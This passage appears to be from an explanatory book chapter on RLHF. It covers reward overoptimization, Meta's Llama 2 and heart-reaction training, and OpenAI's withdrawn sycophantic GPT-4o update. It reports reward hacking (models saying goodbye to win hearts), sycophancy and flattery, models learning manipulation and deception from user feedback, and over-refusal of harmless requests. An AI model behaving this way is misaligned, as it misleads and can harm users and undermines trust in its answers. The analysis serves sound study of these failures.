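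R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The curve rises, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and falls. If a were 1 and b were 0.4, the true score would peak at a KL divergence of about 20, and by 148 the whole gain would be gone. The chat model's training score would still be rising.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality.

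### New comparisons against old ones

To keep the reward model up to date as the chat model changed, Anthropic's researchers collected new comparisons from crowdworkers about once a week, using their best chat models. They added these to the old comparisons and retrained both the reward model and the chat model from scratch. RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the data diverse.

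Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to one trained without the weekly data. But the newer models were also trained on about 20% more comparisons and with better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. Using the same settings and total amount of data, they trained one chat model on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the starting model and another on about 15,000 from each of the three sources in the table above. Crowdworkers compared snapshots of the two models from different points in training and clearly preferred the model trained on the mixed data.

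So replacing old comparisons with newer ones helps even when the dataset doesn't grow. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weekly RLHF models, because another third of the mixture came from picking the best of several answers. The researchers also acknowledge that the workers were probably getting better at the job over the course of the project, which would favour the later data.

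Workers chatted with two versions at once and chose between their answers at every turn, and the researchers converted the win rates to Elo scores. The snapshots' scores rose substantially during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted.

To find out why, the researchers applied the reward model to the conversations that the workers had held, and its estimate came much closer to the workers' verdict. During training it had scored a single answer at the end of a conversation that other models had started, whereas in the live test the competing versions wrote every turn. A significant part of the error therefore came from testing on conversations that differed from the live ones. The rest came from the reward model's misjudgements and possibly from inconsistent preferences across pairings.

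Newer data were also harder to learn from. The final reward model matched the workers' choice in 74% of test comparisons between answers from the starting model, 70% of those between best-of-several answers and 67% of those between answers from the weekly models. When both answers are good, the difference between them is smaller and people disagree more about which is better.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later studied repeated rounds systematically, again with a gold-standard reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model, instead of continuing from the latest one, was most robust, though it left less room to optimise.

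### Llama 2-Chat: fourteen weekly batches

Meta ran the same loop with far more data. According to *Llama 2* (2023), hired annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, and the final three made up 45% of the total. No data came from users of Meta's products.

Meta had planned to rely more on demonstrations. It collected 27,540 of them for SFT, then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as its annotators' own. It therefore shifted its effort to comparisons. Annotators wrote a query, saw answers from two versions of the model, and chose one. They moved from simple queries to harder ones, but the share of pairs they rated nearly equal still rose sharply from batch to batch, because both answers were now usually good.

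Companies that buy preference data still get it in weekly batches. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, that runs for six weeks. The team hopes to see the data visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. If the model doesn't improve, the team has to keep paying for comparisons between answers from a model it doesn't trust.

### Degrees of preference

Meta's annotators also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Instead of discarding this information, Meta added it to the reward model's loss as a margin, m:

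loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

The preferred answer now has to score more than m above the other before the loss becomes small. Meta tried two sets of margins. For a "significantly better" answer, m was 1 in the small set and 3 in the large one, falling in steps to 0 for a negligible difference. If an answer rated significantly better leads by 0.8 points, the loss is 0.37 without a margin, 0.80 with the small margin and 2.31 with the large one. Training with a margin therefore pushes the reward model strongly to widen the gap.

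The table gives the share of comparisons in which the helpfulness reward model picked the annotator's choice.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margin accounts for how strongly people preferred one response, which the Bradley-Terry formula leaves out, but it improved overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. It also pushed scores toward the extremes, which can destabilize PPO. With a margin, the gap between two scores no longer translates directly into a predicted win rate.

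### Separate scores for helpfulness and safety

Anthropic found that reward models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did worse than chance on the other. It trained a single reward model on both kinds of data, and larger models handled the mixture better. Meta instead trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the safety score if the query was on a list of risky ones or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

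For instance, a detailed answer about how organisers set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. Under the rule, it would get 0.21 if the query was on the list and 0.98 otherwise. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe answers, so the list of risky queries mattered a great deal.

### Five versions and three kinds of judge

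Meta trained five RLHF versions, V1 to V5. Up to V4, it used only rejection sampling. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated all the answers, and Meta trained both it and the smaller models on the best ones. After V4, Meta added PPO on top of rejection sampling.

The researchers chose among candidates within each round using the reward models' scores, which cost almost nothing to obtain. As a precaution against reward hacking, they had annotators rate a set of answers from 1 to 7, and the reward models' scores rose with the ratings. They also scored each version with a more general reward model trained on public data, and its scores never diverged from those of their own models. They suspected that the regular updates had helped.

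Meta compared each version of Llama 2-Chat with its predecessor without extra annotation. Both versions wrote answers for the next batch, so the comparisons collected for training also showed which version people preferred on new prompts. To test safety, Meta reused prompts that had drawn unsafe answers from earlier versions. On average, a new candidate answered 90% of them safely.

Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with an outside model, the March 2023 GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, and the result depended on the judge. Meta's reward models scored Llama 2-Chat higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness after V3. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was smaller, but the latest version still won over 60% of comparisons. People compared the 70-billion-parameter model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 helpfulness queries, with three raters for each. Llama 2-Chat won 36%, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Counting each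 tie as half a win gives a win rate of about 52%.

The queries differed between these tests, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the human result was nearly level, and the lead was smaller than the effect of one detail of the set-up. The researchers had given ChatGPT the same opening instructions as Llama 2-Chat, telling it to be helpful, respectful and honest. When they removed these instructions, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose from 36% to 44%. The test also contained no coding or reasoning queries, and on factual questions raters sometimes preferred Llama 2-Chat's style when both answers were correct.

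### The version that got worse at rhyming

V3 was better than V2 overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. The researchers found this by reading its answers, since the decline was not visible in the overall results, which had kept improving.

Up to that point, each version had trained only on answers from the one before, so V3 learned from V2's best answers and from none of V1's. *Llama 2* attributes the loss to forgetting without establishing the exact cause. A possible cause is that Meta started every new RLHF version from the base model, so a skill could pass from one version to the next only through the chosen answers. If V2 rhymed a little less often than V1, or the reward model gave little weight to rhyme, V3 would have had fewer good examples to learn from, and V4 fewer still. Restarting from the base model stops errors from building up in the network, but it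 makes the choice of training data more important.

For later versions, the researchers instead drew on the best answers from all earlier rounds, including those used for V1 and V2. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures, so it's unknown how much of its rhyming ability V3 had lost or how much of it later versions recovered.

The fix keeps old answers in the training data as examples, while the reward model still learns from fresh comparisons. An old poem that rhymes well is as good an example as a new one, but an old comparison between two bad answers is little help in predicting which of two good answers people would prefer.

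Other losses also didn't show up in the average scores. Meta trained six variants with increasing amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 samples, while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed. The average helpfulness score stayed the same, but the model refused more harmless requests as the safety data increased. Even with all the safety data, it refused only about 0.05% of ordinary queries. It refused a much larger share of 210 harmless queries that the researchers had written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

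The early RLHF versions also stopped following instructions meant to last for a whole conversation, such as playing a certain character. In a test of recall for such details, the model succeeded every time at the second turn, 10% of the time at the fourth and never at the sixth. After V3, Meta fixed this by generating conversations with the instruction attached to every user message, deleting it from all but the first, and training the model on the results. The model then recalled the details through all 20 turns tested.

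### Counting what an update loses

Researchers can now measure losses like these by counting "negative flips", queries that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that become wrong. Suppose the old version answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 82. If the negative flip rate is 10%, the new version has lost eight correct answers and gained ten. Average accuracy rises by two points, but a user who depended on one of the eight lost answers sees only a decline.

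*MUSCLE* (2024) measured flips when developers replaced one pre-trained model with another, for example Llama 1 with Llama 2. Rates exceeded 60% in the worst cases, though on tasks such as summarisation even a slight drop in a continuous score can count as a flip. Flips were more common when the overall gain was small. If the same holds for rounds of preference training, a company that ships frequent small improvements should expect each one to hide many losses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether signals available when a model answers could identify the flips, and found none that worked universally.

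It's less clear whether larger models forget less. In Anthropic's experiments, RLHF lowered benchmark scores for small models but raised them for models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained no worked examples. The larger models improved without the pre-training text that InstructGPT had needed. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that large models can learn new behaviour without losing old skills. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites a study of repeated instruction tuning that found the opposite trend, with forgetting growing worse as models went from 1 to 7 billion parameters. Both findings may be right, since the two studies used different training methods and mostly different model sizes.

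The training method seems to affect how much a model forgets. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT learned a new task faster than reinforcement learning but disrupted more of the network's existing circuits and lost more of its earlier abilities. Rejection sampling trains the model the same way as SFT, which may have made V3 more vulnerable to forgetting. The comparison is loose, however, because V3 trained on answers from a close relative of itself. Another remedy is to average a model's weights from before and after RLHF. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists this among several ways to trade some alignment for better retention.

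*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta continued this process with six rounds of rejection sampling and SFT followed by DPO, which needed less compute than PPO and produced models that followed instructions better. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but dropped the margin, which helped little once the data had grown. For DPO, it used mainly the newest batches, whose answers came from the best models of earlier rounds.

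Repeated DPO can compound errors if each round uses the last chat model as its reference model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that the next round then measures change against a model trained on noisy preferences, so that model's errors can carry over and grow.

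## Meta AI: training on heart reactions

InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2-Chat all learned from people hired to judge answers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that this is a weakness in a product with a huge number of users. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so training on their choices optimises for what researchers think users want, while users have other goals and circumstances. The team therefore trained Meta's assistant, Meta AI, partly on the heart reactions that users can attach to messages. They treat a heart as a practical stand-in for satisfaction, not a measure of it.

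They give no figures on how much annotators and users disagree, but figures are available for an earlier Meta project. BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022, let users give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) had some of these messages judged by three crowdworkers each. The crowdworkers agreed with users fairly well about good messages but poorly about bad ones. A majority called 90% of the liked messages good, compared with 83% of unrated messages, but a majority also approved 53% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical and 38% of those marked as off topic.

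The researchers trained a good-or-bad reward model on both kinds of label and used it to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its responses good, up from 85.3%, and users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its messages, up from 2.12%. Some users had tried to mislead the chatbot, so the researchers dropped the ratings of anyone who disagreed too often with the reward model's predictions. This raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on users' ratings alone from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8% with about a quarter as many labels. However, crowdworkers had also labelled the test set, which gave their labels an advantage.

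### Choosing the heart

Meta AI's users can react to a message by holding a finger on it and choosing a heart. They do this for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues also considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They say that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes" and that checking it comes later.

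To check the link with long-term satisfaction, they tested whether the share of messages a new user reacted to on the first day was related to whether that user was still active 8 to 14 days later. They adjusted for factors such as how many prompts the user sent and how often the user generated images.

| First-day signal, 10 percentage points higher | Odds ratio for returning |
|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 |
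| Thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 |

An odds ratio of 1.08 means 8% higher odds. If 30% of users normally return, that means a return rate of 31.6%. All three results were statistically significant, and hearts had the strongest positive link. But these are correlations, and users chose whether to react. Someone who already likes the assistant is more likely both to leave hearts and to come back, so the results don't show whether a model that earns more hearts will keep more users.

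The step of 10 percentage points is also very large for a signal this rare. A user who never leaves a heart would have to start leaving one on one in ten messages to move up a single step.

### A reward model without pairs

The Bradley-Terry loss needs a preferred and a rejected answer, and a heart comes with only one answer. Han and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart, yes or no. Its input is the message, the prompt before it and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. If p is the predicted probability of a heart, the loss is

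loss = −ln p if the user left a heart, and −ln(1 − p) if not

The training set had a million examples. At the natural rate, about a thousand would have had hearts, and a model that always predicted no heart would have been right 99.9% of the time. The researchers therefore raised the share of hearts to 10%. This multiplied the odds of a heart in the training data by about 111, so the model's outputs are useful for ranking answers but don't estimate the natural heart rate.

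The "no" examples are weak evidence. Even a user who is delighted with an answer usually leaves no reaction, and the training set then gives that answer the same "no" label as one that annoyed the user.

A more serious problem is that it is hard to tell why a user gave a heart. In a preference pair, both answers follow the same conversation, so only the answers can explain the choice. Hearts come from different conversations, so one answer may get a heart and another may get none because the first user was in a better mood, or was chatting about a wedding instead of a tax form.

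Han and colleagues used Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons to test what is lost by training without pairs. They kept one answer from each pair at random, labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not, and trained a model to predict the label. This model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more training data.

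That's encouraging, but the experiment removes the hardest part of the problem. The researchers kept an answer at random, so every conversation was equally likely to be labeled 1 or 0, and neither the topic nor the user's mood could help predict the label. In real heart data, both are strongly correlated with the label because hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing.

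The finished model had an AUROC of 0.85 on 5,000 later conversations, meaning that it scored a message with a heart above one without 85% of the time. The two messages usually come from different conversations, so part of the 85% may come from recognising conversations in which people leave hearts. The model's scores correlated only weakly with message length (0.10), which removed one easy route to reward hacking. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it would probably help only with tone and style.

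### Forecasting live reactions

A company could use such a reward model without training on it. Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions of the chat model, each with a rate of heart reactions known from an A/B test. They had every version answer the same 10,000 user prompts and averaged the reward model's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the measured changes in hearts.

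They recommend using the score to check a candidate version before exposing any users to it, because one that scores lower than the current version will probably get fewer hearts. They would combine it with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. The same approach worked for several other user signals, but they warn that slow outcomes such as retention are much harder to forecast from individual answers.

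With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.95 runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Even a correlation of 0.80 would be useful, but the published chart has no numbers on its axes, so outsiders can't tell how far off the forecast might be for a single release.

None of the ten versions had trained directly on hearts. Their scores differed for other reasons, and training had not pushed the chat model toward answers that the reward model overrates. Training on the score can push it toward those answers.

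### Three rewards and three weights

In the next experiment, Han and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model using three reward models. The helpfulness model was trained on annotators' preference pairs, the safety model on pairs that experts had labelled for violations, and the third on heart reactions. Each scored answers to its own set of prompts: instruction and reasoning tasks for helpfulness, prompts designed to provoke harmful answers for safety, and ordinary user prompts for hearts.

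The training method was close to rejection sampling, with four answers to each prompt and an added KL penalty. Unlike the Llama 2-Chat procedure, it updated the model continually over about 10,000 steps, so later answers came from the updated model. One run took a day or two on 256 Nvidia H100 chips.

The researchers trained three versions, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Hearts therefore had 0%, 9% and 23% of the total weight, and the shares for helpfulness and safety fell as the weight on hearts rose.

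### What the A/B test found

Meta assigned users at random to one of the three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each. The table combines the live results with the laboratory scores.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts (live) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
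| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The versions ranked in the order forecast, and the one with the highest heart score received the most hearts. The 28% gain is relative. The rate rose from 0.100% to 0.128%, or 280 more hearts per million prompts.

The increase in heart reactions doesn't imply a matching gain in retention. If the earlier correlation were entirely causal, a rise of 0.028 percentage points in the rate of heart reactions would raise the odds of a user's return by about 0.02%. The published A/B test results don't include retention.

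The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. Heart reactions increased most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% (0.07 points) for the moderate version and 16% (0.25 points) for the aggressive version. The percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. If the point differences were typical gaps, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that annotators would prefer the baseline to the moderate version in about 52% of comparisons and to the aggressive version in about 56%.

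The aggressive version clearly won on hearts but would probably have lost a head-to-head test judged by annotators. By Han and colleagues' own argument, users should overrule annotators when the two conflict. But their heart model barely distinguished true answers from false ones, and the helpfulness model had been trained on reasoning and instruction following, where a warm tone doesn't make up for a wrong answer. They compromised on the moderate version, which they judged to be a healthy balance.

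### How certain the gains are

The researchers calculated their margins of error as if each prompt were an independent trial. With N prompts per version and heart rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is then

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/N + p₂(1 − p₂)/N)

For the moderate version, this gives a 95% interval from +0.7% to +19% and a p-value of 0.034. If the versions being compared were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 3.4% of the time. For the aggressive version, the interval is +19% to +37%, and chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large.

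But Meta assigned each user, rather than each prompt, to a version, and one user sends many prompts. Most people never leave hearts, but some leave them often. If a few of those people end up in one group by chance, all their prompts do too, and the formula treats each prompt as separate evidence even though they come from the same few people.

In *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, Bakshy and Eckles (2013) randomly split users of Facebook's search into groups that all saw the same version of it, so any difference in how often the groups clicked on results was noise. With two weeks of data, a method that treated every observation as independent found a significant difference nearly 50% of the time, when it should have done so 5% of the time. Grouping the observations by user brought the error rate down to the expected level.

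Leaving aside the part that concerns repeated items such as advertisements, their variance formula says that the true variance exceeds the naive one by a factor of

1 + (ν − 1) · ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same user, and ν is the average number of observations from the same user as a given observation, including that observation. In the three Facebook datasets, ν ranged from 18.5 to 35.5.

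Han and colleagues don't give the number of users in their test, but a ν of 20 is a reasonable guess. At that value, the moderate version's result loses significance at the usual 5% level if ρ is above about 0.009. Suppose that one user in twenty leaves hearts, on 2% of messages, and the other nineteen never do. The overall rate is then 0.1%, as in the real data, ρ is 0.019, and the variance is 36% larger than the formula assumes. This raises the moderate version's p-value from 0.034 to about 0.07. The aggressive version's result would lose significance only if the variance were about nine times what the formula assumes, which would require a ρ of 0.42 at the same ν.

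The 28% gain is therefore reliable as a measure of hearts, but the 9.7% gain is uncertain. This matters because the researchers favour the moderate version, which produced the smaller gain. A larger test could settle the question, and the correct calculation isn't difficult. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) describes a standard way to estimate the variance from each user's totals when a company assigns users to test groups but measures results per page or prompt.

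### Fewer hearts for a refusal

People rarely leave a heart when an assistant refuses a request, even when the refusal is right. The heart model learned this pattern and sometimes gave proper refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried using a small safety classifier to remove the examples responsible from its training data, but that made little difference. They left the data mostly unfiltered, including adversarial examples, and relied on the safety reward to counteract the problem.

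It did so only in part. The share of unsafe answers on the safety prompts rose by 1.4 points in the moderate version and 1.3 in the aggressive one. Tripling the weight on hearts did not increase it further, but the size of the prompt set isn't published, and the difference between the two versions could be noise. False refusals fell slightly in both, so the moderate version refused fewer harmless requests as well as fewer harmful ones.

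A small average loss may also hide a larger loss among a few users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception to get positive feedback.

### Learning to say goodbye

Users often leave a heart as a closing gesture after the assistant has helped. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The heart comes at the end because the conversation went well, but the reward model learns only that farewells and hearts go together. A chat model trained on its scores can then get a higher reward by saying goodbye, whether or not the conversation went well.

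The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and the high-scoring reply said how nice it had been to chat and wished them a wonderful day. In another, the user typed gibberish several times in a row, and the aggressive version said goodbye each time.

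A subtler example may matter more. When a user said that their day was going badly, the baseline sympathised and asked what was on their mind. The reply with the higher heart score began in nearly the same words, but instead of asking a question, it said that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources. This reply is pleasant, but it gives the user less reason to explain what is wrong.

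Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because only that version repeated its goodbyes turn after turn. But the moderate version already shows about 60% of the aggressive version's increase in "bye" and all of its drop in follow-up questions, with roughly a third of its gain in hearts. Looking for absurd conversations, as they did, detects the habit only after it has become ridiculous.

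Saying "bye" more often can't directly account for much of the 28% gain in hearts. If the extra goodbyes earned hearts at twice the average rate, as earlier ones did, they would have raised the total by about 2%. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone.

Shorter conversations may also have contributed to the increase. The heart rate is the number of hearts divided by the number of prompts, and users may well send fewer prompts to an assistant that says goodbye early and asks fewer questions. If they left the same number of hearts per conversation but sent 22% fewer prompts, the rate would rise by 28%. The researchers don't report prompts or hearts per user, either of which would show whether this happened. They do say that the hack may come at the expense of longer-term engagement.

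The proposed release check would not have caught any of this. The aggressive version had the best heart score of the three candidates and, as the reward model forecast, went on to earn the most hearts. The mistake was assuming that more hearts meant a better assistant.

In practice, they tried several weights and avoided the highest. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. They expect the helpfulness model to accept a goodbye at the end of a conversation and mark it down elsewhere. The training framework they adapted, which several of the same researchers had developed, was designed for such conditions. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) explains that it maximises a reward among answers that satisfy a set of constraints, but Han and colleagues had combined their three goals by weight instead. *CharacterFlywheel*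 reports that Meta's team for character chatbots later stopped using such signals as a direct target for reinforcement learning. One reason was that thumbs-ups also cluster around friendly endings, a bias the paper connects with the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

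## GPT-4o in April 2025: an update users preferred and OpenAI withdrew

Meta's researchers saw that the version of their model with the most hearts said goodbye to people who had only just said hello, and they favoured a milder version. In April 2025 OpenAI faced a similar choice with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It released the version that users liked best, but withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

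OpenAI published two explanations, the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In November, the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which reconstructed the events from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. The company and its employees agree on the main events but differ on how clearly the staff saw the problem before launch.

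### How OpenAI built and reviewed an update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, combined them in a single model and evaluated the result. After SFT, reinforcement learning used several reward signals at once: whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. OpenAI says the choice and weighting of these signals shape the finished model, but it doesn't publish the weighting.

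OpenAI then reviewed each candidate in several ways. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress. Finally, it ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use.

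None of these tests tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

### The candidate called HH

Engineers produced many versions of the April update, each with a slightly different recipe. OpenAI ran A/B tests on the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers from one of these versions, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

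OpenAI is vaguer, writing only that the A/B tests "seemed to indicate" that the people who tried the model liked it. It gives no win rate, number of users or length of test, so outsiders can't tell how much HH won by.

A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a channel on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, to discuss the model's sycophancy. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. But OpenAI's account alone suggests that the company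 had only a vague hint of the problem, while the employees say their colleagues had already identified it.

The update had good test scores and users liked it, but the testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI followed the users' preference and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### Four days in April

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI itself listed more serious faults, saying that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

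Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm from the update. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback returned hundreds of millions of people to GG, the version from late March, which was also sycophantic, though less so than the version OpenAI withdrew. Altman had just complained on X that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. They report that OpenAI didn't want to go back any further because the March update had improved ChatGPT's mathematics, science and coding.

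There were signs of trouble in March, before HH, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many crises would have happened with a less agreeable model. HH was live for only a few days, so withdrawing it could not have ended the problem.

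### How several good changes could make a bad model

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

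A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, and each of three changes shifts the total by 0.4 points in favour of flattery. The flattering answer is still 0.6 points behind with any one change and 0.2 behind with any two, but it is 0.2 ahead with all three.

The model's behaviour changes far more abruptly than these numbers do. As explained earlier, ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(difference in score/β). At β = 0.1, the odds of flattery are about 1/400 of the reference model's odds with one change, about 1/7 with two, and more than 7 times with all three. An engineer who tested each change separately would have found that all three models rarely flattered users.

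This account is plausible, but OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and said only that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely" to have amplified the shift. According to the Times, OpenAI's teams reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports an experiment in which the same model was trained without the thumbs signal for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs data.

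There is also reason to doubt that the new signal was the whole cause. OpenAI introduced it with the April update, but Altman said that GG, the March version, was already too sycophantic. Thumbs ratings may have influenced GG in some other way, since OpenAI describes them as a regular part of how it teaches its models. Or the cause may lie in the other rewards, or in the preferences of the people who supply them.

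### What the A/B test could not reveal

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. If users give more thumbs-ups to flattery, a model trained on thumbs-ups will flatter more and then get more thumbs-ups in the test. Side-by-side choices and return visits may not be independent checks either, because users who enjoy flattery may also choose the flattering answer and return more often.

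The choice of baseline caused a separate problem. Testing a new version against the last one measures only the difference between them, so it misses any fault they share. Suppose GG endorsed 30% of users' mistaken claims and HH endorsed 45%. After the rollback, a new candidate that also endorsed 30% would match GG and appear harmless.

Also comparing each candidate with a much older version, which protects against inconsistent preferences, would not have helped much. If an old version endorsed only 15% of mistaken claims and users like to hear that they are right, it would have lost by a wider margin than a recent one, and the drift would have looked like steady progress. OpenAI lacked a measurement that doesn't depend on which answer people like, such as the share of mistaken claims that each version endorses on a fixed set of questions.

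The users most at risk were also few. In a sample of conversations after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. In an A/B test with 100,000 users on each version, about 70 people in each group would show such signs. Even if the new version harmed all of them, their ratings would be too few to change the average noticeably, and some might well rate it highly.

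The return rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that using it caused the harm, since lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more. But because of this pattern, a rise in daily visits isn't evidence that users are better off.

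### Does preference data reward agreement?

Researchers had suspected for years that preference training and sycophancy were linked. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised a text more when the user said they had written it or liked it. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

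To find out whether people's preferences were responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to these features, which predicted the preferred answer correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but agreement with the user consistently had one of the strongest effects, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

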